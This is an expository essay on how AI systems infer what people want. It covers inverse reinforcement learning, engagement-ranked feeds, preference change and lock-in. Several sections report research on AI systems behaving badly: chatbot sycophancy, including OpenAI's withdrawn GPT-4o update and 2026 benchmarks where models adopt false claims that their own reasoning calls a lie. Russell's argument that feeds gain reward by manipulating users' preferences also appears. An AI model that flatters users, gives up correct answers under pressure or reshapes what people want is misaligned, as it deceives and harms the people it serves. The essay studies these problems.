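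Skalse and Abate proved that, in almost any environment, even a tiny error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. Estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

Wrong assumptions about the consequences of actions have a similar effect. In another of their examples, a person moves across a grid whose floor may be slippery. On a slippery floor, a step to the right lands straight to the right or on either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function might assign 1 to each of those landings, and another might assign −1 to landing straight to the right and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the step always lands straight to the right, the first assigns it 1 and the second −1. A system could therefore go badly wrong if it misjudged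 what the person believed about the floor.

Small differences in observed behaviour can also imply very different preferences. Somebody who chooses cake 51 times in 100 and somebody who chooses it 49 times behave almost identically, but under noisy rationality they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate found that similar behaviour can come from very different reward functions even when people with very weak preferences are excluded.

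These are worst-case results, in which one bad example is enough to defeat a guarantee. Few people face a choice like the gym that costs 900 and repays 1,000, and a system that considered only plausible reward functions might avoid many such errors, as long as the true one was among them. Experiments are also a little more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work by Chan and others, who tested many models of human bias. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. However, learning better models from data has proved difficult in practice.

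### Discounting that changes with time

The gym example assumes that each step of delay shrinks a reward's weight by the same factor. Studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. This puts extra weight on the present, so people may buy a gym membership and then go home when it is time to exercise. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what a system could learn about such a person if it knew exactly how she discounts and had unlimited data.

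Suppose that k is 1, so that a reward one step away counts for half, and that going home is again worth 5. If the gym gives the dieter −10 now and 20 one step later, she values it at −10 + 20/2 = 0 and goes home. If the gym gives her nothing now or later, she also values it at 0 and goes home. Someone who discounted by a constant factor of 0.9 per step would value the first gym at −10 + 18 = 8 and go there, but would skip the second. The system cannot tell from the dieter's behaviour whether she would be better off at the gym.

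Adding random errors to her choices does not remove the ambiguity, because both versions of the gym give her the same values and so the same probabilities of each choice. Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment whenever the person's weight for the next step differs from the steady discounter's. Their proof covers people who stick to their original plan, people who keep making plans they later abandon, and people who foresee their own changes of mind. Unlike the errors from a wrong discount factor, this ambiguity remains even when the model of the person is correct.

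It also involves a judgement about what is best for her. Calling the steady discounter's choice the best one treats her extra concern for the present as a mistake. Many people would agree, at least about exercise, but her behaviour is no evidence that they are right.

### Assumptions that people share

People judge each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must be relying on something besides the behaviour they see. The two researchers call it a normative assumption. This is a belief about which wants are likely, or about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and people cannot learn it from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions and enough data would let a system infer the rest.

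In the dieter's case, a few assumptions might be enough. Almost nobody aims for the opposite of everything they do, or throws cake away for fun. What people decide calmly in the morning is usually a better guide to what they want than what they do when the cake is in front of them. Anyone who accepts these assumptions will conclude that the dieter's will lapsed. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle to everyday guesses about people than it first appears, though a programmer still has to build the assumptions into the system.

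Even if we could look inside a person's head, we would still need assumptions to work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house that only one possible hand could beat. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confident play that he holds the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to trust that the variable labelled "cards" really represented the cards, and a brain's nerve cells don't have even those labels to guide us.

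People also don't share all their assumptions about human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. In such cases, a system that relied on supposedly common knowledge about human weakness would be using assumptions that only some people hold.

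Language is the most useful addition to observed behaviour. The dieter can say that she wishes she had left the cake alone. The theorem still applies, because speech is also behaviour, and an anti-rational dieter would say the opposite of what she wanted. But if the system assumes that people usually tell the truth about what they want, it doesn't need a separate assumption for every bias. This assumption only has to be approximately true. People are poor at naming hidden influences on their choices, but they report quite accurately what they were weighing up, and the dieter's regret is closer to the kind of thing they report well.

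### Language models as a source of assumptions

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain their own and each other's behaviour. If it is told about a dieter who bins her cake every morning and eats cake every night, it will probably mention temptation, and it is unlikely to suggest that she enjoys binning cake. A developer could use the model to supply the assumptions that inverse reinforcement learning lacks, without writing them down.

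Recent models are still only moderately good at recognising preferences from behaviour. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the preference behind demonstrations of tasks. The model was right about 63% of the time for preferences between options and 52% of the time for preferences about sequences of steps. After demonstrations by somebody who always washed fruit before cutting it, the model often left out the washing. In these cases it failed to spot a pattern in what somebody did, and spotting a pattern is easier than deciding whether the person wanted to follow it.

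Training a model to be helpful may also make it worse at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model trained only to predict text and a version trained further to match human preferences. They tested how well the models predicted more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base models outperformed the other versions by nearly ten to one.

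The further-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games, on choices between lotteries and on the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the extra training pushes models towards what people ought to do according to theory, and away from the retaliation and returned favours that develop over several rounds. A model with this bias might predict that the dieter will act more sensibly than she does, and so classify some of her lapses as wishes. Base models would be better for predicting her behaviour, but even a perfect prediction would not rule out any of the four accounts.

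Some researchers estimate preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for games played by language models rather than people. It assumes a particular form for the players' preferences and a model of how each player expects the game to unfold. An action's value can change with the planning assumptions even when the preferences stay fixed, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The method makes progress by fixing some of those assumptions in advance.

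The theorem therefore still holds, but language models make it easier to supply the kind of assumption it requires, because they can draw on ordinary human judgement about motives. That judgement comes from the people who wrote the text and trained the model, and it may suit an American dieter better than an Indian one. A developer could not detect a bad assumption by checking the system's predictions against what the dieter does in the evenings, because every account of her motives predicts her behaviour equally well. The developer would have to ask her, and assume that she was telling the truth.

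## What happens when a system optimises only what it can measure?

Platforms rarely know what their users would say they want, so most still rank content by engagement. This assumes that people want more of whatever they click on, which is like assuming that a dieter who eats cake wants more cake. The assumption is sometimes right. When it is wrong, the damage depends on what other than wanting keeps people clicking.

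### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. In the paper's model, the platform wants its users to be as well off as possible but can observe only how long they stay.

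Each user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness, and the user then continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead.

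The user therefore watches 1/(1 − q) items that the reflective self wants, on average, and then another p/(1 − p) that it does not. The expected number of items T and the user's expected net gain S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both are zero. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items watched (T) | Net gain (S) |
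|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.75, time on the platform more than doubles and the user's gain falls by three-quarters. Just above 0.8, the user quits, and viewing drops from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a company can vary only the moreishness, the setting that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a net gain of zero. The company would see engagement climb steadily until its users deleted the app. It could not predict this from session length, because users who view an average of five items could have a gain of either 1 or 10.

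Moreish content can be good for the user, since gripping videos are often better. If v rises with moreishness as 3 + 2p, the user's gain rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. Even without any impulse, users can spend more time and gain less. A company might stretch a repair tutorial over several videos, so that q rises to 0.8 and v falls to 1.5. The user then watches five items instead of two and gains 2.5 instead of 4.

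The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann said nobody can avoid normative assumptions of this kind, but a tired viewer might dispute this one. The model also assumes that tastes are fixed, so it cannot represent someone who comes to want the clips.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) examined what the ranking selected for 806 users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered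 questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because both sets depended on whom people followed, the comparison largely separates the algorithm's effect from that choice.

Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers said the political tweets it chose made them feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The algorithm's choices also made readers happier (0.12), angrier, sadder and more anxious.

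Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter had also found in experiments that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore strongest for politics and weak for the rest of the feed.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It also cut attacks on the reader's own side while leaving attacks on the other side at about the same level. A company that ranked by stated preference might therefore give people a more pleasant feed with less from their opponents. When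 the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, the feed contained far fewer of them and did not give readers extra exposure to their own side.

This last exercise was limited to a pool of only twenty tweets, about half of them already selected for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained any. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit measured their reactions to single tweets, which can annoy people without changing their politics. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months, other researchers found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between supporters of different parties.

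### Quick reactions and deliberate choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) studies how the speed of people's choices affects the algorithms that learn from them. In a laboratory experiment, more automatic behaviour led to more biased algorithms. The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. One ranked friends' posts in the News Feed, where people react fairly automatically. The other suggested new friends under "People You May Know", where people choose more deliberately.

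Agan and colleagues found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Facebook ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users even when those users had expressed the same desire to see them, which suggests that the feed wasn't simply giving people what they wanted.

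The two algorithms do different jobs with different data, so the audit alone cannot show that quick reactions caused the bias. The laboratory result makes that explanation more plausible. But quick reactions would not explain every bias, since the Twitter participants favoured their own political side when they had time to think about each tweet. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their political allies is partly considered, which may not be true of their preference for friends of their own race.

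Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states instead of just predicting their behaviour. This is difficult because, as with the dieter, the same behaviour fits several mental states. Agan and colleagues made progress because they had people's reports of what they wanted to see as well as their clicks.

### Approval as a proxy

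Chatbots can please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy, even though developers can ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

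OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the company gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

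The tests before launch measured mostly the same thing as the training. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. In an earlier post, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

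Asking people what they want does not by itself solve the problem of measuring only part of it. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to a careless click, but users give it when they read an answer, before they know how the advice will turn out. Someone who asks whether to send their resignation by text message may give a thumbs-up to enthusiastic encouragement, and learn only after resigning whether it was good advice.

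### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

How often current models flatter users or give in to them depends heavily on how hard the tester pushes. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who sent five messages seeking approval or agreement that the facts did not support. In one example, an anxious employee wants help to justify manipulating test data before a performance review. A second model judged the conversations. Across 390 scenarios, the share with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 and 27% for GPT-6 Astra to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half the scenarios or more. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

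Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed. This made the test harder, so these percentages do not estimate how often models flatter people in ordinary use.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue with a model for up to 25 turns. The user insisted on a false claim in 100 conversations and on a stereotype in another 100. The researchers counted a collapse when the model asserted the user's view as its own.

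| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include between 2% and 8% of questions that the model got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have raised its own score, though a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

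A model can give in without losing the right answer. In a 25-turn conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, longer than most people would argue about the subject, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. At the twelfth turn it agreed that they measure weight, even though its written reasoning had described agreeing as a lie. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in.

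Developers' own figures can look much better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

 The audit counts excessive praise, agreement and apology that nobody asked for, so good scores on it are compatible with giving in under pressure.

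Developers can reduce sycophancy with instructions, but these can also make a model colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%. In a separate set of conversations, however, the share in which it ignored or distorted users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy to 25% with almost no coldness, although the researchers had written it to suit their own scoring rules. They advise against training models on their judge's scores, because a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target (Goodhart's law).

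Optimising for approval may also limit flattery, because people may dislike too much of it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. In their experiment with 1,500 people, 62% of the considerations a typical chatbot raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share rose to 77%, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, likewise found that trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell.

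A developer who maximised approval might therefore stop well short of constant flattery, but users could still prefer more flattery than is best for them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also making decisions such as how to invest or share money, and somebody who has just quarrelled with a partner may want more agreement than those participants did.

### When engagement is a good guide

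Defenders of engagement can point out that people mostly watch what they like, and Kleinberg and colleagues agree that this is often true. They proved that maximising engagement leaves users nearly as well off as possible when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. The field studies also offer some support. Twitter's users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and Facebook tended to rank posts higher when people said they wanted to see them.

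What people say they want can also be a poor guide. The viewer who asks for nine lectures on a Sunday morning may be describing the person he would like to be. People cannot ask for a musician they have never heard of, but a system that tracks what they play might find one they love. An evening of clips after a hard day may be what the viewer needs, even if he says otherwise at the weekend.

These points are a good answer to the claim that engagement is always a bad proxy. But they don't help a company that has never checked whether its content is more like salad or potato chips, which it can't learn from the length of its users' sessions.

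### Data that would separate the cases

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the very moreish case in the table, their formulas imply that a session of three items leaves the user about 2.2 better off on average, while a session of ten leaves the user about 1.5 worse off. When the content is instead interesting for longer, a session of ten leaves the user 20 better off. A company needs far fewer survey answers to detect such a pattern than to rank every video.

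Companies can gather some useful evidence without a survey. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the company is probably making its content more moreish. It can also suggest a break in the feed. People who are still enjoying themselves will carry on, while those who were staying only on impulse will tend to leave. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. All these inferences depend on the designer's judgement about how breaks and autoplay affect people.

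A chatbot developer could ask users to rate an answer immediately and again a week later, after the advice has had time to succeed or fail. If users rate an answer highly at first but poorly a week later, it probably flattered them.

Testing whether a wish is merely aspirational takes longer. The video service could randomly pick half of the viewers who ask for more lectures, show them more, and find out a month later whether they wanted to keep the change. If most of them switched back and were glad they had, their clicks were a better guide than their wish. The opposite would be true if they kept the lectures, unless the month itself had given them a taste for lectures.

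## What happens when a person changes after the system has learned?

A viewer's tastes can change within a month for reasons unrelated to the video service. Even if the service had learned his preferences perfectly, its record would then describe what he used to want.

### Changes over hours, years and decades

The fastest changes come from the body. Someone who wants breakfast at eight does not want a second one at nine. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research in which hunger and arousal changed people's impatience and their judgement of risk. Carroll and colleagues doubt that having eaten enough should count as a change of preference, since the person's preference may always have been to eat breakfast only when hungry. But current methods of learning from feedback do not separate appetite from taste, so a system that asks at nine may infer that the person dislikes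 breakfast.

Habits and skills gradually change what people want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people often come to want something after they start doing it. People also tend to prefer activities they find easy, so practice can change their tastes. A child who hates the violin in the first week may love it three years later, but a questionnaire at the start could not have detected this preference because it did not exist yet.

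Ageing changes people more slowly still. According to the studies that Kanwal and Tran survey, adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peers, while older people increasingly care about emotional stability and close relationships. Whole societies change too. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that the conditions of people's early lives shape their core values, so a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones.

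People also change by reflecting on what they want. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have racist instincts and wish they did not, and call this wish a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. If such a person works to lose those instincts and gradually succeeds, a system that learned from their old behaviour will keep catering to those instincts.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

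In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each keep one of two products, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, mainly when the choice had been difficult. The classic explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something good, so they persuade themselves that it was not so good. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes a version of this design for simulated participants. In that version, a choice is hard if the participant rated the two items within one point of each other on an eight-point scale, and easy if the ratings were at least three points apart.

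Keith Chen and Jane Risen later found a flaw in this design. As *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) explains, people who never changed their minds could produce the same results. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a radio, but her ratings vary a little from day to day, and on the first day she rates both 5.5. She will probably choose the toaster, because she likes it more. If many women like her rate the products again, the daily variations cancel out and the ratings average 6 and 5. A one-point gap has appeared although nobody's liking has changed, because the choice only revealed which product the women already preferred.

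Chen and Risen therefore added a control group that gave both sets of ratings before choosing. This group's choices also reveal their tastes, but came too late to affect the second ratings. If choosing changes liking, the gap should grow more among people who choose between the two ratings. Kanwal and Tran conclude from later research that choosing does change preferences, most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

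The choice-blindness experiments avoid the same flaw in another way. The people whose later choices shifted towards a face had rejected it at first, so an existing preference for it cannot explain the shift.

The effect probably matters little to a vegetarian who turns down beef. It matters more to someone who knows nothing about jazz and picks an album almost at random, because the pick may start a real preference.

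### Present bias

Carroll and colleagues imagine another Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

One possible explanation is present bias, the extra weight people give to the present, which also keeps them from using their gym memberships. Suppose a takeaway on Friday evening is worth 10 to Alice and feeling well on Saturday is worth 15, but she can have only one. She counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value.

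| When Alice compares them | Takeaway on Friday | Feeling well on Saturday | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 7.5 | Feeling well |
| Friday evening | 10 | 7.5 | The takeaway |

On Friday her preference reverses, although she has learned nothing new about food or her health. The takeaway is now immediate, so its weight doubles, while Saturday is still in the future.

A person who discounted the future at a constant rate would not change her mind like this. If each day of delay multiplied a value by d, she would compare 10d⁴ with 15d⁵ on Monday, and 10 with 15d on Friday. The Monday values are the Friday values multiplied by d⁴, so she would prefer the same option on both days.

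An assistant that learned Alice's preferences on Monday will refuse her order on Friday. If it learned them on Friday evening instead, it might schedule a takeaway for the following Friday, which she would reject if asked on Monday. Relearning every few days does not help much, because each new estimate is right for one day and wrong for another.

A better model would account for the delay and could predict both that she hopes on Monday not to get the takeaway and that she will want it on Friday. Those predictions would not settle whether the assistant should place the order.

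### Which self should the assistant serve?

Alice may have changed her mind for some other reason. She may just be hungry, her doctor may have told her that the health problem has gone, or she may have decided after months of thought that she would rather enjoy her food than live a little longer. Most people would want the assistant to comply in the second case, and many would in the third, but its record of her two requests could be identical in all three. It can ask her why she changed her mind, but her answer may not show which case it is, because people can usually think of a good reason to eat when they are hungry.

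Many theories identify a person's real interests with what they would want if they had full information, enough time and no pressure, which would favour whichever Alice is calmer. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard depends on meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. Such a person might see the cautious plans she makes on Mondays as the mistake.

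Carroll and colleagues adapt a harder case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek has one greatest ambition, to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He is not pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. An assistant that judged everything by his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would come to dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10. An assistant that gave priority to his later view would leave him alone, and his greatest wish would go unfulfilled. Warning him that he will be unhappy does not settle the matter, because he has already accepted that.

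Many people would side with the earlier Alice but the later Derek, so neither "trust the first preference" nor "trust the last" matches their judgements. Carroll and colleagues use another example to show why a more sophisticated rule might also fail. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She does not want a nudge while she is tired. Once exercise has given her energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired.

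| Who is judging | Leave her alone | Nudge her |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Diana when energised | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if it had already made him a believer. Most people would probably side with the energised Diana, and with Bob as he was before he believed. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike, so it will contradict one of these judgements.

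If the numbers included facts such as how each person came to change, a system could tell Diana from Bob. But somebody would still have to decide that exercise is an acceptable way to acquire a preference and that a stream of conspiracy theories is not. Carroll and colleagues also prove that a problem with changing preferences can always be rewritten as one with a single fixed reward function, if somebody first specifies how to score the whole course of events. Specifying that score already involves deciding how much each self counts.

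### Lock-in

A developer can avoid the decision by training a system once and leaving it alone, but this favours the person's earlier self by default. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developer learns what kinds of reply Charlie likes, then trains the chatbot to give him those replies over many conversations. If he approved of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. This is lock-in, in which a system keeps a person or a society holding preferences they would otherwise have given up.

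The developer could ask Charlie again every month and retrain the chatbot on his answers. This works if he changes his mind regardless of what the chatbot tells him. For example, if a friend makes him doubt his old way of thinking, his next answers will reflect it. But retraining may fail if the chatbot's encouragement prevents that doubt. Charlie will then sincerely give the same answers every month, just as a man whose views are naturally stable would. To tell the two apart, the developer would need to know what Charlie would have thought without the chatbot.

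### Lock-in across a society

Could the same thing happen to everybody at once? Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a society in which every person has a personal AI assistant. The model represents a person's values, V, as a point in a space with many dimensions. Another point, E, stands for the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions, and it moves as those conditions change. The assistant keeps its own estimate of the person's values, M, and updates it at each step:

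M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

A higher λ means that the assistant updates faster. Meanwhile, the person's values change by

α(M − V) + w(E − V),

plus a pull towards the values of their neighbours and some small random changes. The first term is the assistant's pull towards its estimate of the person, which always reflects their past values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences its user. The second term represents people learning from experience how to live in the world as it now is.

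If conditions drift at a constant speed, a single person with an assistant eventually lags behind them by (α + λ)/(λw) steps. The table uses the paper's default of w = 0.05.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Person behind conditions | Assistant behind person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 2 steps |

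At the default settings, shown in the second row, the assistant doubles the person's lag. A stronger pull triples that lag, yet the assistant's estimate stays exactly as close to the person as before. A developer who checked only how well assistants matched their users would not notice the difference, and the users might not either. In the model, people rely on an assistant when it matches their values, so they keep using it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

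In a simulation of 1,000 people and their assistants, people with weakly influential assistants (α = 0.1) adapted quickly after a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People with strongly influential assistants (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using them heavily. In a test with other sudden changes, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

The effect compounds if social conditions depend on people's values, as laws and institutions do. Tomašev and colleagues call the result double stagnation, because people slow down their institutions as well as themselves. If institutions respond to public values as quickly as individuals learn from experience, the paper's formula implies that, without assistants, society would change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With assistants, that fraction would fall to a third if α equalled λ, and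 to a seventh if α were five times λ.

Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that assistants pull people towards their past values, and work out what would follow, so their results are not evidence that assistants are having this effect. They also assume that conditions move in the right direction, which makes it unsurprising that a stronger pull does more harm. They admit that a society may drift towards something worse, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that an attachment to older values would then be useful. The model also keeps the same people in the population throughout, which leaves out the generational replacement that Inglehart considered so important. Young people could bring new values into the society, although they might also grow up with assistants of their own.

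### When frequent updating is enough

Many preferences change too slowly for this to matter much. Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, even though wants and moods come and go. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that strong personalisation provides consistency when conditions are static or change very slowly. In their model, once a person's conditions stop changing, the assistant's estimate eventually catches up and its pull on the person disappears.

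For everyday tasks, frequent updating usually handles changes well. Somebody who switches from coffee to tea needs an assistant that notices within a few days, and a wrong order in the meantime does little harm. The table also supports frequent updating, since raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the person's lag from 120 steps to 40. But a system can update too fast. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment may make it swing back and forth, as when a nephew's visit fills a video feed with cartoons.

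However, updating faster does not help Alice. On Monday she asked her assistant not to follow her latest wishes, and the faster it updates, the more completely it follows them.

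## Does a system gain by changing the people it serves?

Charlie's chatbot holds him to his old habits of thought because its developer measured his preferences once and kept using the result. Stuart Russell worries about systems that continually measure their users' preferences. If a system's reward depends on what its users want at each moment, it may get more reward by changing what they want to something easier to provide.

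### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers a feed built to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people things they like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a feed might get more clicks by pushing its users towards extremes. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes his description of an algorithm that learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its own reward. The algorithm does not have to represent minds to do this. A user's taste affects the click rate, as the time of day does, but the algorithm's actions can change the user's taste.

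Suppose one user clicks on half the posts she sees, with no pattern the feed can detect, while another clicks on nine in ten posts that attack a certain politician. If the feed chooses its posts well, it gets 50 clicks per 100 posts from the first user and 90 from the second. If showing the first user attacks on the politician for a few weeks would make her click like the second, the feed would gain 40 clicks per 100 posts from then on.

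A system scores higher when users have preferences it can easily satisfy. Predictability alone is not enough, since somebody who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for some tastes, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one. Their model represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a similar list x. The user's engagement with the item is u·x, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Somebody who likes cooking and football equally, at 0.5 each, has an engagement of 0.5 with a video about only cooking, while an enthusiast with 1 for cooking and 0 for football has an engagement of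 1.

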